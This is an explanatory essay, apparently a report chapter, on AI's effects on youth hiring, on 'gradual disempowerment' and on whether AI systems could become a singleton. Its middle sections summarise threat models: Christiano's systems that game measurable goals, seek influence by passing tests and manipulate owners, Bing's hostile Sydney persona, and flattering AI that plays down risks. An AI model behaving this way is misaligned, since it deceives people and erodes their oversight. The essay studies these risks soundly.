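The gap came from hiring, not from employers dismissing young people. Workers of all ages became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and for young people that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed work as in the least exposed work. Like the insurer, firms seem to have let people leave and hired fewer replacements.

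The study's best evidence on AI's role comes from conversations with Claude, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated into uses in which AI does the task and uses in which it helps a person do it. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the first kind of use, and this association shrank with age. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly more in occupations with more of the second kind.

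A possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written, teachable knowledge. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which Hayek's followers thought a central planner would lack. A foreman who can hear that a furnace is too hot may therefore be safer, for a while, than a trainee who knows only the manual.

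### Longer searches for work

If firms hire less, unemployment can rise without a single extra dismissal. Let d be the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment settles at

u = d / (d + f)

If d is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment is 3.8% and the average search lasts four months. If f falls to 20%, the search lasts five months and unemployment rises to 4.8%.

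Unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers, according to *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published in November. The study found that workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving their jobs any faster than before. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also found larger falls in job-finding among highly exposed workers, and in how often they switched jobs.

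Finding work has also become harder in occupations less exposed to AI. In *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers. The fall was steepest for highly exposed people with a strong attachment to work, but this group is too small to explain the total. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

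Studies of both Britain and the US have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI since 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. These findings do not amount to a collapse in employment, however. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, when employers added 29,000 jobs.

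Slower hiring can still add up. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would imply. This estimate depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued. By count, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

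### Studies that find little or nothing

If AI is closing off entry-level work, new graduates should have trouble finding jobs every summer, when most of them start looking. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. For people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education, they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

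Fairlie and Wu mainly use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in unemployment among recent graduates with the change in a comparison group. If both rise by one point, the estimated effect specific to recent graduates is zero. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. They still found none after including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, even though this raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two points.

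The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Its analysis of 14 October 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

EPI's *Class of 2026* uses a comparison like Fairlie and Wu's to argue that AI is not the cause. Unemployment has risen over the last three years for young workers both with and without degrees, and those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The argument has some force, but it assumes AI has not affected young people without degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree: the most exposed ones shrank while the least exposed grew.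 If workers without degrees, such as receptionists, are also losing jobs to AI, comparing them with graduates will hide part of its effect.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls, to June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% employment gap |
| Kaymak | Movements in and out of unemployment since late 2022 | More and less exposed occupations | Longer searches and higher unemployment in exposed work |
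| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, to August 2026 | Recent graduates and two other groups, over five summers | No significant rise |
| Yale Budget Lab, as reported by EconoTimes | Measures of AI use, employment and unemployment | Jobs with more and less AI use | No clear connection |

Some of these results can be true together, because payrolls and unemployment rates measure different things. Suppose that of 100 graduates who would once have gone into exposed occupations, 81 still do, 15 take jobs in cafés or warehouses and 4 are unemployed. The payroll study would show a gap of 19%, while unemployment in the group would be only four points higher. If this group made up a third of all recent graduates, the overall rate would rise by little more than one point, which a survey could easily miss.

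Evidence suggests that graduates do change course like this. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points for people with the most exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate does not capture this kind of loss, because a graduate who wanted to write software but serves coffee instead counts as employed.

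The Current Population Survey represents the whole country, but it includes few people of a given age in a given occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its figures very noisy at that level. A study that finds "no significant rise" may therefore have missed a moderate one. The payroll data cover many people, but they come from ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms and have a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

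A comparison with the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey, shows how much this may matter. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore more believable for office-based industries than for the economy as a whole, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the mismatch.

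The choice of starting date can also change the answer. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the summers from 2022 to 2025. If AI had already been reducing entry-level hiring for three years, the earlier summers would contain part of the effect, and 2026 would not stand out. They chose 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces for an effect to show. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom they quote, goes further and says that until December 2025 AI could not do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, something else caused most of the gap that opened before then.

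The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work is the cause. New staff learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. OPB also reports that the New York Fed found firms less likely to hire recent graduates for remote roles, and Fairlie and Wu found some sign of the same pattern.

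The effects of remote work and AI on employment are hard to separate because both affect people who work at a computer. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for remote work only reduces the gap to 15. The pattern also appears among bank tellers, receptionists and others who cannot easily work from home. Remote work probably explains part of the decline, but apparently not all of it.

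Adjusting for education makes more difference, cutting the 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it cuts 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, so the effects of exposure and education are hard to separate. If young graduates are doing worse for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower figures are the better estimates. But if AI hurts graduates because it has learned what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

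Deming is right that the timing complicates the case that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations rose sharply in relative terms early in the pandemic and was falling again well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 13 points and has fallen by about 30 since its mid-2020 peak. The 13-point gain had disappeared by November 2022, so if employment had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then. It continued for more than three years, even after interest rates came down. The pandemic boom is therefore a poor explanation for the later decline, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did.

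Researchers within the US central bank also disagree. At the Dallas Fed, Smith (2026) concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has probably reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently. Earlier that year, Smith's colleagues Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that greater exposure to AI was associated with declining employment only among younger workers, and thought the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

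These two views are compatible and close to what most of the studies support. Nobody has found economy-wide job losses from AI. Where researchers do find an effect, it mostly falls on young people in exposed occupations and works through hiring. A partial exception is *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), which uses claims for unemployment insurance, made by people who have lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the group's results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Insurance claims are a rough guide, however, because natural disasters and seasonal trends also affect them, as Equitable Growth notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

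These data describe the recent past. The payroll records stop in June 2026, and a firm that buys a better model in October may not change its hiring until the following year. The data are therefore weak evidence that AI's effect will stay small.

### Who loses, and for how long

So far, the people who lose most are mainly those who would otherwise have been hired. Young women may be losing more than young men. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women of every age work in occupations more exposed to AI than men's, and that employment fell more steeply for young women. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most. Experienced staff have mostly kept their jobs, and some have probably gained from handing the dull parts to AI.

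Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and was gone after about ten, mainly because the graduates moved to better employers. That recovery depends on firms hiring again after the recession, but a firm that has automated its junior work may never reopen those jobs.

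Losing an established job costs workers more. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s after at least six years with the same employer. Five years or more after the layoff, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have without it. Steven Davis and von Wachter later found that, over the 20 years after a mass layoff, US men lost an average of 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

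The lower figure, which matches today's unemployment rate, is probably too low for a claims clerk whom AI displaces. It comes from layoffs of all kinds, and many of those workers could look for the same kind of job elsewhere. A clerk can't do that if every insurer has bought similar software. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska found that displaced workers lose more when the technology in their occupation is changing, because they often have to move to a lower-paid occupation. They attribute about 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. A clerk on $50,000 who moves to a job that pays $37,500 loses $125,000 over ten years, not counting the months without pay.

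Long job searches add to these losses. The share of job seekers who have been looking for six months or more is higher than before the pandemic for most combinations of age and education, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026). People with four years of college are still less likely than others to search that long, but their advantage is shrinking.

Losing junior roles may eventually hurt employers too. EconoTimes reports that the former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff will come from if those roles disappear. An insurer that closes its training scheme saves money immediately and can rely on its experienced staff for some years. When they retire, it will need people who can spot a wrong settlement, and people have usually learned to do that by settling claims.

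## How lost jobs could become lost political influence

A claims clerk works for an insurer, pays tax to the government and spends money at local shops. The clerk can withhold some of this by striking, moving away or shopping elsewhere, which gives employers and politicians a reason to listen. If AI settles the claims, the clerk loses a salary and much of that leverage. *Gradual disempowerment* is the same loss across a whole society, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their contributions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case that this could happen, and could become permanent, without any AI trying to seize power.

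### Christiano's version of 2019

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Training by trial and error needs a score, so AI would improve fastest at raising scores. Christiano imagined something like the hospital's false records in every institution at once. Police would cut reported crime by discouraging complaints, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers.

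In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would notice and fix some of the flawed measures. He thought the repairs would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would need AI trained on some other measurable goal to do the work. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

He also described a "bang", in which training might produce some systems that seek influence. These would be hard to weed out, because doing well in tests is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off such a failure.

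Both versions assume that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues mostly drop that assumption. They argue that people could lose influence even if every system followed its instructions, because the instructions would come from companies and governments that no longer needed the public. This is the new part of their argument, and most of the criticism has focused on it.

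### Why institutions serve people

The argument has five steps:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and consent.
2. AI can replace much of what people contribute.
3. Competition rewards organisations that make the replacement.
4. The resulting changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
5. Beyond some point, people can no longer reverse the loss.

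The first step covers votes, strikes and boycotts, but also the influence people have because the economy needs their work. A government that wants a growing economy has to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of influence matters more than voting but is easy to overlook because every society has had it. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for taxes and military service. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes.

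This history is good evidence that being needed helped people gain rights, but weaker evidence that they would lose those rights once nobody needed them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because pensioners vote and because the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. If the owners of AI paid for everyone else, they would not have that second reason, since they would not expect to end up in the same position.

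It is also unclear how much influence ordinary people have to lose. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy outcomes on 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had almost no effect on the outcomes after accounting for the views of rich people and organised interests. Other political scientists replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. In that case, average citizens could quickly start getting their way less often if AI gave the two groups different interests.

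### From the payroll to the treasury

Taxes are the clearest link between jobs and political influence. In fiscal year 2024, the US federal government got about 49% of its revenue from personal income tax and 35% from payroll taxes, but only 11% from corporate income tax. Personal income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, but much of it comes from wages.

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. The last column below uses the earlier example in which output grows tenfold and wages only double.

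| | Today | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 70 | 880 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 10.5 | 132 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 22.5 | 168 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 53% | 21% |

In the early stage, government revenue falls even though the economy has grown by a tenth, and more people need help. Carvalho expects governments to respond by making a deal with the AI industry in which companies and capital pay more tax and the industry gains a say in how governments spend it. Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to just over 17% would be enough to restore the lost revenue, but this would be difficult because the companies that would have to pay it also have the most money for lobbying.

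The late stage worries Kulveit and colleagues more. The government is now seven times as rich and could treat its citizens better than ever, but it would also lose much less by treating them badly. For example, a year of schooling might cost the state $15,000 and raise a pupil's later earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $36,000 (ignoring interest), so it has a financial reason to pay for the schooling. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $500 a year, the state gets back only $6,000 and needs another reason to educate its citizens.

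Governments need people's cooperation as well as their money. Officials can question an order, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats soldiers' families risks a coup. AI that did the work of officials, police and soldiers would remove much of this restraint on rulers.

Most of this chain is still a forecast. The employment studies found no economy-wide job losses. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Carvalho cites research that puts the share at its lowest since the Great Depression, but most of that decline came before AI was widely used.

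### What oil states suggest

Some governments already fund themselves with money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and the usual examples are monarchies and dictatorships with large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what taxing AI profits might do: a government that collects little tax from its citizens needs their agreement less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

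The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. But oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

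If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. It also matters what the country was like beforehand. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. It didn't become a dictatorship either, but this is weaker evidence because a US state could hardly have become one. The dividend is not entirely safe, since the governor cut it by about half in 2016. Overall, oil seems more likely to keep dictators in office than to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

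An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo supports the narrower claim that taxes make people take part in politics. Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in the city of Kananga that covered randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely than residents of untaxed ones to attend a town meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. People there were paying a new tax to a weak state, so it is hard to know whether Europeans who stopped paying an old one would lose interest in politics.

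Oil is also an imperfect comparison for AI. Even the richest oil state still needs human police and officials, and an oilfield can't move abroad, whereas AI companies can shift profits between countries. Carvalho points out that governments outside the US could lose their income tax revenue and have trouble taxing American AI companies instead. These countries would have the unemployment without an equivalent of oil money, and might resemble bankrupt welfare states more than Gulf monarchies.

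### Competition between firms and between states

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to companies that don't. AI works around the clock, and a firm can copy it rather than spend years training each new worker. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Once a firm expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train anyone for it, as with the insurer that closed its training scheme. The resulting shortage of trained people is another reason to automate.

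Competition rewards companies for replacing people with AI only when the AI does the work well enough. There is some evidence that companies are already replacing people at individual tasks. Hiring of young people has slowed most in occupations where AI does the work itself, although the cause is still disputed. AI does not yet seem good enough to run whole businesses. The shop and café that Andon Labs put under AI managers lost money, so a rival with a human manager would probably have beaten them.

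The most detailed criticism of the argument is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. One objection is that competition pushes people to give up decisions but not ownership. An investor can let AI trade all day without supervision and still keep the profits. Another is that rivalry may not be strong enough to ruin the people at the top, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their leaders have strong reasons to avoid losing power. That seems right about the leaders, but it is less reassuring for the clerks, who have no part in those dealings.

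### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that parts of society can harm one another through their influence, although people usually expect them to correct one another, as when governments regulate companies. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly pay for lobbying and advertising that made further automation easier, and then earn more from that automation.

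Remedies for one part of the problem can also worsen another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it protects them from the labour market but gains power over them. A clerk who used to pay tax now depends on a benefit that the government can cut. If citizens get more direct control over the state to prevent this, whatever shapes their opinions gains more influence over the state, and by then that may be AI.

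The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three. In the past, ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, spread and respond to ideas by itself, which would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and users could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text.

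Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train their models to avoid behaving like it, so the case also shows people correcting a problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people would still choose what to watch and read, and that those who chose badly would visibly suffer for it, so others could copy the people who were doing well. This is reasonable to expect for habits whose effects show up within a few years, but less so for ideas that take a generation to do damage.

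### Carvalho's scenario

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the bigger danger is what some people could do to others with AI. He describes a worst case, which he does not claim is likely. It begins with governments exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data to keep up with rival countries. With state backing, these companies can borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that use their models.

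They could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose the insurer pays $500,000 a year for AI that saves it $2 million in wages. Once the clerks have gone and their office has closed, the supplier can raise its price to nearly $2 million, because going back to human clerks would be slow and expensive. This works only if the insurer can't switch to a similar model from another supplier. Carvalho accepts that cheap models would weaken the threat, and he thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model in January 2025. But he thinks companies that build products on cheap models could still come to dominate their markets.

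The second part of the scenario doesn't depend on a few companies controlling AI. Even a feudal lord had obligations to his peasants and blacksmith, because he needed them to grow food and shoe the horses. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and it buys and sells so little that the state has few transactions to tax. Under those conditions, Carvalho sees no material reason for the rich to support public schools or a basic income, and he expects democratic institutions to break down.

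The car factory example is also a reply to the common objection that companies would lose money by impoverishing their own customers. That is true of companies as a group, if they want to go on selling to the public. But the insurer's 100 clerks buy only a tiny fraction of its policies, so it gains by cutting their wages whatever other firms do. And owners who can produce what they want directly may eventually need few customers.

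Carvalho's third fear is that people will become less capable. He notes that Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the median contestant to beating 85% of contestants. A student who reads this may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, AI will beat a larger share of the next generation even if it doesn't improve, and employers will automate more. This loop is possible, but there is little evidence of it on the scale he describes. Children still learn chess decades after computers became unbeatable, although few of them expect to earn a living from it. AI tutors could also make learning easier.

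### Whether owning capital protects people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if human wages disappear, people will still receive the income that AI produces, because they own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies, computers and land. If they do earn wages, those wages should stay low because more AI systems can be copied, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. People who know nothing about investing could have AI invest for them.

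This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would become poor, but a much weaker one to the idea that most individuals would. In the US, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the bottom half own about 1%. The notes acknowledge this and predict that economic power will become much more concentrated.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even large owners would be safe. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and a great deal of political power, but lost ground to entrepreneurs as factories became more productive than land. Today's shareholders could try to own a little of everything, but they can't buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet, and when it is founded, its founders may keep most of it.

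Small losses of wealth can add up over a long period of growth. Suppose people own everything at first. Each time the economy doubles, they miss out on 10% of the new wealth that their holdings would have brought them, and they never recover it. Their share of total wealth falls by 5% with each doubling. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times as large and their share is down to 60%.

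They would still be about 600 times richer, so calling them poor would be odd. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but decide less and less. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment through goods in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose 1,000-fold while people's wealth rose 600-fold, they could afford 40% less land than before.

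However, the aristocrats lost out to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to own property or control it in practice, and the law does not generally let them own it today. Until that changes, the comparison with the aristocracy is better evidence that today's rich might lose out to a new elite than that humanity will lose out to AI.

Control without ownership is easier to imagine. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51% of a holding company, which buys 51% of ten other companies, each of which buys 51% of ten more. The investor has about 30% of the money at stake but controls the whole group, while the other owners control nothing. Christiano expected AI advisers to gain a similar kind of control. Investors would still "own" profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they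 had succeeded.

### If everyone had a loyal AI

According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, truthful advisers would solve that problem. Once developers know how to make AI honest and loyal, people could ask it whether they were losing control and what to do about it. Each citizen could also have an AI that represented their political interests. The notes therefore rate scenarios in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though they present this as a guess.

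They also set out what would have to be true for the argument to describe a separate danger. AI would have to be loyal enough not to seize power, but unreliable enough to mislead people about where things were heading. It would have to stay that way for years, while millions of AI researchers worked on the problem. Competition would have to be too strong for the leaders of a few states and companies to restrain. And AI would need a way to gain wealth or authority at the expense of those leaders as well as everyone else.

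The second half of the notes tries to construct such a world, and the result is more convincing than expected. In this scenario, which requires no technical failure, about 20 companies build leading models and hundreds more adapt and sell them. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so most companies sell that. Honest AI remains available, but people who ignore it treat its warnings as an attack on their status.

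Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that AI serves humanity's long-term interests, gradual disempowerment becomes unlikely almost by definition. But "aligned" can also mean that an AI does what its developer wants, which is closer to what companies sell today, and such an AI may help a company carry out plans that are bad for the public.

Good advice also does little for someone without leverage. An honest AI could tell the insurer's 100 clerks that their jobs will be gone in two years and that they should organise now. That would be useful because a strike would still hurt the insurer. If the clerks got the same advice two years later, it would still be true but far less useful, because the insurer would no longer need their work.

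### Resistance and redesign

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat the public as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could speed itself up, but Jedlička finds in their account almost no ways people's reactions could slow it down. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide into powerlessness without serious conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on how studios use AI.

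He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's welfare states and labour laws may soften the shock, and China's government can restrict AI more tightly if it wants to. This is a good reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be global. They would answer that cautious countries might fall behind economically and militarily, leaving the most power in the countries where people had lost the most influence.

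Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers won because studios needed scripts. Strikes depend on employers needing the strikers' labour, and whether the police can contain a protest partly determines its success. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that it helped suppress further unrest. This is some of the best current evidence for any part of the argument, although it comes from a state that was already authoritarian.

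Societies could change their institutions before people lose their leverage. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and juries, because an industry can't easily buy influence over people before anyone knows who they will be. The industry could still lobby them once they were chosen, and they would have less experience than professional politicians. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for ordinary people's interests, along with indicators of how much influence people still have, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

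*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this is less worrying because a slow danger gives people time to study it and to use better AI against it. But a slow loss may never produce an obvious moment to act. Christiano thought there might be no point at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose it.

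Automation has not caused a permanent loss of political influence so far. Governments can still tax AI companies, voters can still replace governments, and most firms would stop working within days if their staff stayed at home. The claim that the loss could become permanent therefore has the least direct evidence. It is also hard to test in advance, because testing it would mean trying to regain influence after losing it.

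## Whether many AI systems could act as one

A clerk who has lost all influence gains little from knowing whether one AI planner or ten thousand separate systems caused the loss. The two scenarios may also be less distinct than they seem, because many systems can sometimes do together what a single system would have done. One way to judge how closely they act as one is to compare their combined behaviour with what a single optimiser would choose if it controlled the same resources.

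### One project far ahead

The most direct way to end up with one system is for one project to get far ahead of all the others. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, and so become a singleton. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains that such a lead might arise once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, because its abilities might then grow so fast that a rival project only a year behind would never matter.

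The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this since 2008. He asks how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else combined. A system that is good at most things probably needs thousands of good parts, and a team that improves one part usually sells access to it, which helps its rivals too. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that innovation is rarely that "lumpy", meaning that progress seldom arrives in a few huge pieces.

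Much of this dispute is about the gap between two growth rates. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the world's capacity for AI research. Its own capacity doubles every P months, and everyone else's doubles every W months. The project overtakes the rest of the world combined after

t = log₂(99) / (1/P − 1/W)

months. If the project doubles every month and the others every year, that takes about seven months. If the project doubles every ten months instead, it takes 33 years. Fast progress is not enough by itself. If both sides in the second case sped up tenfold, the project would still need more than three years, and its rivals could spend that time copying its ideas or hiring its staff.

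Recent leads in AI capability have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped a combined index of AI capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, as of July 2026, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In March 2026, 22 points separated the best models of the first and fourth companies in a ranking based on people's votes (Stanford HAI, 2026). With a gap of that size, voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time.

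The gap between the leading models and their followers is also small. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. In a separate comparison starting in 2023, it found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months.

These figures support Hanson, but they cover only models that companies have made available. They also measure the gap in months, and AI could greatly increase how much progress happens in a month. If it made research ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Small steps can also add up to a sudden result. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb made hundreds of separate advances, and they needed all of them to produce an explosion.

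Bostrom also makes a historical argument that doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now have international organisations as well. He thinks this trend will more likely than not end in a singleton. But the trend is less steady than he suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

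### Services instead of an agent

Hanson's argument is about how many projects will be near the front of AI development. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, asks whether even extremely capable AI has to be an agent with its own aims. He proposes thinking of it as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an engine part. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, but it would still only translate. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything.

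People who expect a single agent to emerge often appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some function. Drexler answers that this condition is very weak. A system that never acts, or acts only once, meets it, so meeting it doesn't show that a capable system will have broad aims. Several systems that each maximise something also need not maximise anything as a group.

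One example is two insurers that let AI agents set their prices. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions, with insurer A's first.

| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 10 and 10 | 2 and 14 |
| **A cuts its price** | 14 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

A and B each earn more by cutting their price, whatever the other does. If they set prices only once, both cut and earn a total of 12. A single optimiser that owned both insurers would keep both prices high and earn 20. The two agents don't act as one, even if both run on the same model, and their customers benefit.

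Drexler sees such rivalry as a safety feature. A client who doubts one service can ask a competitor, or have one system criticise another's proposals. He also separates building a system from using it, since a translation service doesn't need to redesign itself. This separation still partly holds for today's models. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported little sign that models got better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly, so most of their improvement comes from developers between versions.

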